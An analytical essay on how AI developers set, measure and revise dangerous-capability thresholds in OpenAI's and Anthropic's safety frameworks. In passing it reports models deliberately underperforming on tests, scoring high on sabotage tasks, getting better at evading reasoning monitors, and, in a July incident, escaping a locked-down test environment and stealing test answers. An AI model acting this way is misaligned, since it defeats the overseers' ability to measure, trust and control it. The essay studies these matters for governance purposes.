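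The error is likely to be worst on long tasks, which are often the most relevant to severe harm. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. One simulated attack on a company network takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed, regardless of its capability.

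Even if every score is only a lower bound, a low score can still help clear a model. When testers repeatedly raise the limit on computing time and the score stops rising, they have some evidence that more time wouldn't help. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual limit. A flat curve isn't proof, since different tools might start the score rising again, but it is much better evidence for a rule-out than a single low score. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve.

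The relevant part of the curve depends on who might misuse the model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who may have little money for computing time. Its Critical threshold in cybersecurity also covers what the model can do on its own with suitable tools, and a well-funded attacker could pay for a very long run.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately perform worse than it can. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment tests on Astra. Evaluators can't calculate the size of any such error from the scores.

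### Other errors that more questions don't reduce

Refusals can change a score by more than sampling error does. On the tacit knowledge test, the adjusted score was 27 points higher than the raw one, while the Wilson interval was about 15 points wide. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound on performance, but the bound holds only for the testing method it used, since better elicitation might also have turned some of Astra's wrong answers into correct ones.

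Refusals also depend on which version of the model the tester receives. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening, even though it had the model's own safeguards. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A score from the later version would not have measured the underlying ability, and adding questions would not have fixed that. Testing a version without safeguards would have, and SecureBio had access to one.

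Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's questions or answers in training. It usually raises scores, because the model can recall an answer without having the skill the test is meant to measure. This makes it an exception to the rule that scores are lower bounds. Contamination may explain part of Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but not its whole advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra also did far better on newer flaws it couldn't have seen.

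Contamination is only partly a source of error in biology scores. A model that remembers ProtocolQA's published procedures might do worse on unfamiliar ones. But the knowledge it recalls could also help a novice, so testers shouldn't simply subtract the effect of recall from the score.

Grading errors can move a score either way. Suppose a model's true score is 54%, and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. The measured score will average 0.54 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.02, or 49.5%. Adding a thousand questions would reduce the random variation in that score but would not correct the grader's bias. OpenAI had a similar problem with SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws. The public grader could not reliably identify which part of a program had caused a crash, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to check. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework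 for measuring the reliability of AI graders.

Sometimes the test malfunctions. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and tool-use faults. Such problems can make a capable model look weak, and readers can't detect them from the score alone. OpenAI corrected Astra's published HealthBench results 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. HealthBench doesn't determine Astra's tier, but the same mistake could happen on a test that does.

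A saturated test can't distinguish between the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved its hardest simulated network attack in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but more runs wouldn't show how far the Astra models are above the level the test requires, because a model that barely manages the task and one that finds it easy could both get a perfect result.

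The last of these errors is the difference between a test and the real task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Test scores can therefore overstate practical ability. They can also understate it, because a user can correct a model's mistakes or combine the model with other tools. The lower-bound argument applies to performance on the test, not to how much harm a model could help someone do.

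*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that current thresholds rely too much on capability benchmarks, and proposes using Bayesian networks to connect test results to risk. Such a network divides a threat into linked steps and gives each step probabilities that testers can update as evidence arrives. This would make explicit the assumptions that connect a score to harm. But many of the probabilities would still come from expert judgment, so the final figure could look more precise than it is.

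These problems are growing as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest assessment of models' research abilities, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

### What a margin can absorb

A developer can allow for error by requiring a model to score some distance below the cutoff before ruling the capability out. Other fields call this margin a guard band. It works well for error from the choice of questions, because the developer can calculate the likely size of that error in advance. On ProtocolQA, a one-sided margin at 95% confidence would be about 8 points, so a model would have to score below 46% for the developer to rule the capability out. Astra, at 45.4%, would just meet that requirement. If the margin also covered the error in the cutoff, it would be about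 11 points, and Astra would not meet it.

A margin can cover weak elicitation only to the extent that the developer has measured its effect. Weak elicitation mostly lowers scores, so the developer should add the expected gain from better elicitation to the score before allowing for chance. If more computing time could add 8 points on ProtocolQA, a model would have to score below about 35% to be cleared, well under the median scientist's 42%. Such a strict requirement may be justified for a dangerous capability, but it would leave many models in doubt. The developer would also have to measure the gain again for each new model, since newer models tend to benefit more. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, nobody yet knows how large the margin should be.

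Improving the test corrects for refusals and faulty tools much better than adding a margin does. Contamination requires new questions, because it inflates scores and so already causes false alarms, and a larger margin below the cutoff would only cause more.

Adding a margin to the cutoff doesn't help if the test is saturated, so that every new model passes it, or if it measures the wrong skill. If a model's ability to answer questions about protocols has little to do with whether it can help a novice succeed in a laboratory, the model could score 30 points below the cutoff on ProtocolQA and still provide dangerous help.

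## What happens when a model is at different levels in different domains?

Even if developers could measure every ability perfectly, many models would not fit into a single tier, because abilities improve at different rates. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, treated it as High in biology, and placed it below High in AI self-improvement. Developers can handle such a model in two ways, both of which OpenAI has tried. They can give it one overall rating, set by its most dangerous ability, or they can rate each domain separately and attach different safeguards to each.

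### One rating or several

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI was to score each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every domain, once before adding safeguards and once after. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. One bad score was enough to block a model. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary, a model's score was its highest level in any category:

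overall rating = max(cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, autonomy).

OpenAI explained that reacting to an increase in any one ability erred on the side of safety, because abilities might not improve together. Averaging the levels would have been much less safe, because a model that is Critical in cybersecurity and Low in everything else would rate below Medium (an average of 1.75, if Low counts as 1 and Critical as 4).

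Version 2, from April 2025, has no overall rating. OpenAI rates three domains and lists safeguards for each threshold separately, so a High rating requires different safeguards in different domains. The table shows the main ones for High. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developers' intentions.

| Domain | Security for the model's weights | Safeguards against misuse before external release | Safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
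|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

These differences mostly follow from how the harm would occur. A biological attack needs a malicious user. A model that is good at hacking could also attack the company's own systems, so OpenAI has to consider what the model might do on its own. The danger from self-improvement arises mainly inside the company, where filters on customers' questions would do little.

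The two designs differ less in practice than they appear to. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could lower a High score in cybersecurity with cybersecurity safeguards alone. Under version 2, some safeguards still can't be divided by domain. A filter can block questions about pathogens and allow questions about code, but someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities. The most dangerous domain therefore determines how well the company must protect the weights. A halt on development also applies to the whole model. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, mainly because of its cybersecurity rating, but these measures also protect against other dangers.

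Separate ratings spare users unnecessary restrictions. If a model is dangerous only in cybersecurity, a biologist can use it without running into biology filters. But separate ratings also make the label "High" less informative on its own. Models with the same ratings can also have different safeguards. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement, but adapted the safeguards to "each model's capability profile".

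Anthropic stopped using its safety levels to label whole models, so Claude Opus 4.6 could have ASL-3 protections against biological misuse while being below the threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind's recommended security also depends on the domain. A model at the critical level for both cybersecurity and AI research acceleration would presumably need the stricter security recommended for AI research, since the company can't secure the model's weights separately for each domain.

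### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

Two models released together can also have different ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers both GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company recommends for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, an efficient model for everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High in self-improvement. It was the first model released outside the company to do so, though an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

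A model reaches this threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI has to infer this from tests, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two that the company used in February. In one, the model had to reproduce real changes to OpenAI's internal code, and hidden tests checked the result. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Two sibling models could plausibly differ on work like this, because OpenAI built one for difficult projects and the other for efficiency.

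The split had little effect on the safeguards that OpenAI's framework lists. A High rating in self-improvement requires a certain standard of security for the weights, which both models already had to meet because of their other ratings. The framework also has a general rule that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the associated risk before release, but security is the only specific measure it lists for self-improvement.

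OpenAI did more than the list requires. It announced that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, credits the company with checking alignment and increasing its monitoring in response to Astra's new rating, but doubts that these steps would be enough "if it mattered most". OpenAI chose these steps largely at its own discretion, and it could do less for the next model and still meet the list's requirements.

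Mowshowitz also doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, though he isn't certain. He writes that he would worry more if OpenAI did not already rate both models Critical in cybersecurity. That makes sense for safeguards that protect the whole model, such as security and internal monitoring, but less sense for safeguards against misuse. A filter that blocks hacking requests doesn't block an expert's request for help with a new pathogen, so a high rating in one domain only partly makes up for a rating that is too low in another.

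### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Separate ratings work least well when a danger depends on two abilities at once. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more guarded in the system card, writing that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out.

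Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that holds large developers to their published frameworks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group alleged that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment.

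OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could take a long series of actions without human direction, well enough to carry out a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

| Passage | What it contains | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | A requirement for misalignment safeguards in large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
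| Risks of High cybersecurity | A warning that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | OpenAI's |
| Potential response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is also High or Critical in any domain | Mostly OpenAI's |

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because OpenAI's framework lists the safeguards that a High rating in cybersecurity requires without any condition. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that it didn't look ambiguous to him.

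OpenAI's reading better explains why the requirement exists, because a model that can hack but can't work independently is much less likely to escape its developer's control. Also, if a High rating were enough by itself to trigger the requirement, the passage on long-range autonomy would add little in cybersecurity, although it would still matter for biology and self-improvement. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and the Midas Project argued that the company should have settled any ambiguity before releasing the model. OpenAI published its clarification in the system card on the day of the release.

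Most of the dispute was about whether the requirement applied, because OpenAI did not claim that its existing monitoring would have met it. The company had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but it reviewed that use only afterward. It acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI shows that its safeguards are sufficient.

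Whether the model had long-range autonomy was harder to establish. OpenAI said that it had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. However, the system card contains evidence on both sides:

- OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one, it was the first model that could reliably coordinate an attack over an unstable connection.
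- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work and at least 50 million tokens.
- The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage cyber scenarios.
- In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped without a solution, often because it had asked for hints or given up, and Irregular had to set it going again.

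The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This shows the ability was advanced for its time, but nobody could say whether it was advanced enough because there was no threshold to measure it against.

No public ruling followed, and California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, who said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The article mentions no enforcement action over the February release. OpenAI told Fortune it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

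The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days. They escaped from a locked-down test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw, and stole the answers to the test they were taking. This closely resembles the danger described in the framework's passage on cybersecurity risks. These models were later and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. But it does show that the two abilities could appear in the same models within months, while the second still had no published threshold.

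### When one condition has no threshold

A requirement can reasonably depend on several abilities if the developer can measure all of them. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex is an example. The company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark and a cutoff for each skill. GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough, so OpenAI did not rate it High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

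OpenAI had no robust evaluations and no threshold for long-range autonomy, and used proxies such as TerminalBench. Without a threshold, no score on such a test could have shown that the model had crossed one. When a requirement has a condition that hasn't been measured, whether the requirement applies therefore depends on what the developer assumes.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule High out, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as grounds for not applying the safeguards. If it had used the cybersecurity standard for both, it would very probably have had to apply the safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework.

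OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that two uncertain conditions are less likely to hold together than either one alone. If they are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, there is a 25% chance that both are, which is still far too high to ignore when a missed danger would do much more harm than a false alarm.

The two conditions are not independent. One way for a model to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets. A model that can do this without human direction has much of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, though it may still lack some of it, for example if the attack also requires deceiving people or takes weeks. A model can also reach High just by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which may require less independence. But OpenAI had written that it couldn't rule out either route, so it had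 little reason to be confident about autonomy.

The model's behaviour was another reason for caution. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex tasks that told it to sabotage another model. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was partly of this kind. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on capability questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. If it did the same in a proxy test of autonomy, a low score would be misleading. However, Apollo found low overall rates of covert deception, and OpenAI regarded its own monitoring as evidence that the model was not inclined to misbehave.

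### Capabilities without a tier

Long-range autonomy has no threshold because OpenAI classes it as a Research Category, a capability it studies but does not rate. The framework lists a "potential response" for each Research Category, which is weaker than the requirements for High and Critical.

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model that could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction was Critical in autonomy, and OpenAI could not develop it further until safeguards had reduced the risk. In version 2, the potential response to autonomous replication is to make it a rated domain, so OpenAI would have to write the thresholds and choose the safeguards after finding the capability.

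The newer definition of replication is also narrower, because it applies only if the model's actions add up to severe harm without using capabilities from the domains that OpenAI already rates. A model that spread by hacking into servers would therefore presumably be rated under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but OpenAI could miss a model that replicates using moderate hacking skills, since it would be below High in cybersecurity and outside the definition of replication.

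Another Research Category is the ability and tendency to undermine safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers or hiding weaknesses in code. If OpenAI finds this in a model that is High or Critical in some domain, the potential response is to show that the safeguards still work. This makes sense for an ability that causes little harm by itself but makes other abilities more dangerous. Its weakness, as with the response to autonomy, is that somebody has to decide how much of the ability is enough to count.

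OpenAI treated persuasion as a full domain in 2023 but dropped it in version 2. The 2023 scale started with content about as convincing as a low-quality article. At High, a model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and at Critical it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI's first worked example was a model rated High in persuasion. The company would have to protect the weights from groups such as foreign propagandists and reduce the risk to Medium before releasing the model. Under version 2, OpenAI could release the same model without rating its persuasive ability, although its rules against political manipulation would still apply to users.

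OpenAI argues that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions. The argument is fairly convincing for political influence, where the harm builds up over many conversations and a test before release would reveal little. OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework and expects monitoring after release to work better than advance testing.

The argument is weaker when persuasion is one step in another kind of attack. Hackers often get into a system by tricking an employee, and someone seeking dangerous materials may have to deceive a supplier. The persuasion domain in the 2023 framework included tests of deception and social engineering. Version 2 mentions social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy, which has no threshold either.

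### Can several moderate abilities add up?

A model could be dangerous without reaching a threshold in any domain. Suppose an attack has three steps, each in a different domain, and an unaided attacker has a 10% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 25%, the chance of completing all three rises to 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Testers looking at any one domain would find that the model makes success at that step 2.5 times as likely, but it makes the whole attack almost 16 times as likely to succeed.

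The result changes if the model can't help with one of the steps. If the attacker's chance of completing that step stays at 10%, the attack becomes about six times as likely. If the attacker has no chance of completing it, help with the other two steps makes no difference. Whether moderate abilities add up to a severe risk therefore depends on whether the attack includes a step that only a highly capable model could help with.

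OpenAI seems to have had such steps in mind in 2023, when it warned that its domains were "likely to interact with each other" but described them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. If every route to catastrophe requires a High ability in at least one domain, rating the domains separately is safe. Some evidence supports this premise. Practical laboratory skill seems to be a serious obstacle in biology, and OpenAI found that past severe cyberattacks required proficiency in all three skills. But both findings concern obstacles within a single domain, so they don't rule out an attack made up of several moderately difficult steps in different domains.

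An overall rating based on the highest score does not show whether a model is Medium in one domain or in all four. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework gives even less information because it has no rating below High, so a model just short of High in all three domains gets the same result as one that is weak in all of them. A developer could add up the scores instead, but it would need to know which abilities reinforce each other, and OpenAI has no rule for this.

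Developers have so far handled combinations of capabilities mostly by writing specific combinations into a threshold, as Google DeepMind did for stealth and situational awareness and Anthropic did for sabotage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does something similar for loss of control. Under that framework, a Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

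Combined tiers can create a new kind of borderline case. A model might be excellent at evading monitors but unable to sustain a long project, or the reverse, and OpenAI does not explain which tier it would belong to. This could soon matter, since Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

Direct tests of combinations are rare. Apollo's sabotage tasks come fairly close, because they require both technical skill and a willingness to follow harmful instructions. But Apollo did not test whether the model could also hide the sabotage or get past realistic monitoring, the abilities that would make the combination most dangerous. Simulated cyberattacks combine more skills but usually stay within one domain.

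Users can also combine moderate abilities themselves. Someone planning a cyberattack might split it into many small requests, each looking harmless enough for the model to answer. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition", describes it as "under-studied", and lists it among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex.

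## What happens when the next tier is undefined or is rewritten as models approach it?

OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy when it needed one in February 2026. Developers have a similar problem at the top of their scales, where they must describe models that nobody has built yet. They are mostly guessing if they write the next tier early. Waiting until a model is close lets them learn more, but by then they have a product to release and a reason to set the threshold just above its capabilities. Anthropic has written some tiers early and waited on others, and it publishes reasons for most of its changes, so its policy is the best-documented example.

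### From a promise to a recommendation

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each safety level's evaluations in advance, which meant there would always be a written tier ahead of its best model, but it dropped the promise after 18 months.

Some of the first definitions needed revision even sooner, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One original threshold covered a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and a model that reached it would have needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which calls for more tests and faster preparation but no new safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed this ability, at the level first chosen, required ASL-3 safeguards.

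Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. By then it had defined some capabilities beyond ASL-3. For example, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. But it left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for such a model to "a future update", promising only to describe them before it trained or deployed a model that needed them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed the ASL-4 standards in 2026 without ever clearly defining them.

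In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or against any insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic reasoned that its main weapons threat involved many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it didn't depend on new evidence, and Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to take effect.

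The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended to the industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. It also wrote that listing specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

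Anthropic's earlier commitments had always had conditions. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause to 2023, when it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, Anthropic broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's default was strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

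Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the rewrite mainly affected safeguards for models it had not yet built. The 2023 promise was supposed to settle those safeguards in advance.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. The table shows the wording since then and what Anthropic had to do if a model crossed the threshold.

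| Version | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025: AI R&D-4 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| 2.1, March 2025: AI R&D-5 | A model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
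| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Anthropic's own safety projects; much stronger security and a "strong argument" for safety only as industry recommendations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly explains | As in 3.0 |
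| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much | As in 3.0 |

In February, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. The new threshold, two years' progress in one year, was close to the old AI R&D-5, which Anthropic had already explained using the same test. However, crossing the upper threshold no longer required ASL-4 security.

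In April, after readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic specified that researchers becoming twice as productive would not be enough to meet the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9).

The July revision can also change whether the threshold is met. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its historical pace without AI tools, and the tools restore it to the full pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, which could have met the April definition. It doesn't meet the July definition, because progress is no faster than its historical pace. Anthropic admitted that the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

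### Judging models against a changing threshold

In 2025, Anthropic ruled out automated research if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, since such a model could not replace a researcher either. Once a model can do those tasks, this test can no longer rule out automated research.

Anthropic judged both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to be below AI R&D-4 but reported that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already tried this with Opus 4, which it had also judged to be below the threshold. It wrote a pilot version of the case it expected to need above the threshold and had METR review it (Anthropic, 2025). This was a good way to handle the uncertainty,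 because the rating mattered less if Anthropic did much of the higher tier's work anyway.

Because models had saturated most of the tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five employees at first chose an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

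METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer available in Anthropic's employee survey was "below 50%", so even a unanimous result was compatible with a 40% chance. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Anthropic also told employees that the survey would help rule the next level in or out, and the survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". In the original version of its review, METR objected that one employee had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

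METR also raised a more basic objection, that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out dangerous acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even while people still chose the direction of research.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of other evidence. METR had found limits to Opus 4.6's abilities in its own tests, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A developer can't have evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model.

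In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Opus 4.6. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that discussing the answers with the employees would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but did not do so this time. The initial responses look similar for the two models, but with fewer than 20 people in each survey, they are weak evidence of how far the models differed.

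Anthropic concluded that the automated tests had also stopped providing evidence that models were short of the threshold. On a task that involved speeding up low-level code, Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. The model passed two of the three cutoffs set at 40 hours. It missed the third, for writing a compiler, with a score of 77% against a cutoff of 90%.

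Anthropic therefore measured the pace of progress by combining hundreds of benchmarks into one index and comparing the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company divided the trend. Because the threshold concerned a doubling, the assessment depended heavily on whether AI had caused the acceleration.

Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances and concluded that human research explained them. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so Anthropic needed good evidence to rule AI out. It did not publish the details because it considered the research sensitive, but it gave some of them to external reviewers.

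Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, and the average was about fourfold. It estimated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. Doubling the pace would require about ten times as much uplift, or roughly 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power *a* of productivity, then

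40^*a* = 2, so *a* ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

On these assumptions, a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by about 30%. But if *a* were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace, since 4^0.5 = 2. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how productivity affects progress, which is hard to measure.

Everyday experience was the most important factor in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged from employees' accounts and observations of their work that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing employees. After speeding up some code, for example, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model".

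Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it did not run the old automated research tests. It relied on its findings that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. Anthropic had redacted many of those measures from its public Risk Report in August, so outsiders could check little of the second finding. In that report, Anthropic did acknowledge early signs of acceleration, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also noted.

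None of these later decisions settles whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, which was the test until February. A model may have passed the old AI R&D-4 threshold in 2026 without Anthropic having to say so.

In November, as Zinner reported, Anthropic announced that it had met the current threshold because of what it expected from future models. Under the 2025 policy, crossing AI R&D-5 would have required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. The current policy drops that requirement but imposes other substantial duties. Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and improve its own search for jailbreaks.

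### OpenAI's unwritten safeguards

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, defined Critical capability but left the safeguards for it largely unspecified. The default was to halt development until OpenAI had specified them.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI still could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By then it was already applying stricter controls to Astra and rebuilding its networks so that a single breach would not give access to the internet or to other internal systems. OpenAI also required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it had rated Sol only High in cybersecurity, OpenAI had in effect drawn a new line inside its High tier, defined by comparison with a particular model.

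OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and, on the same day, that its safeguards were sufficient, so the default halt never had to begin. The company had already paused some of the work, however.

Writing the safeguards late had the advantage that OpenAI could base them on a model it could test and on the recent break-in at Hugging Face, whereas in 2025 it would have had to guess. But OpenAI was also setting a standard and judging whether it had met it while a release was waiting. If the framework had listed the safeguards in advance, outsiders could have compared the list with what OpenAI did.

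### Moved lines and corrected guesses

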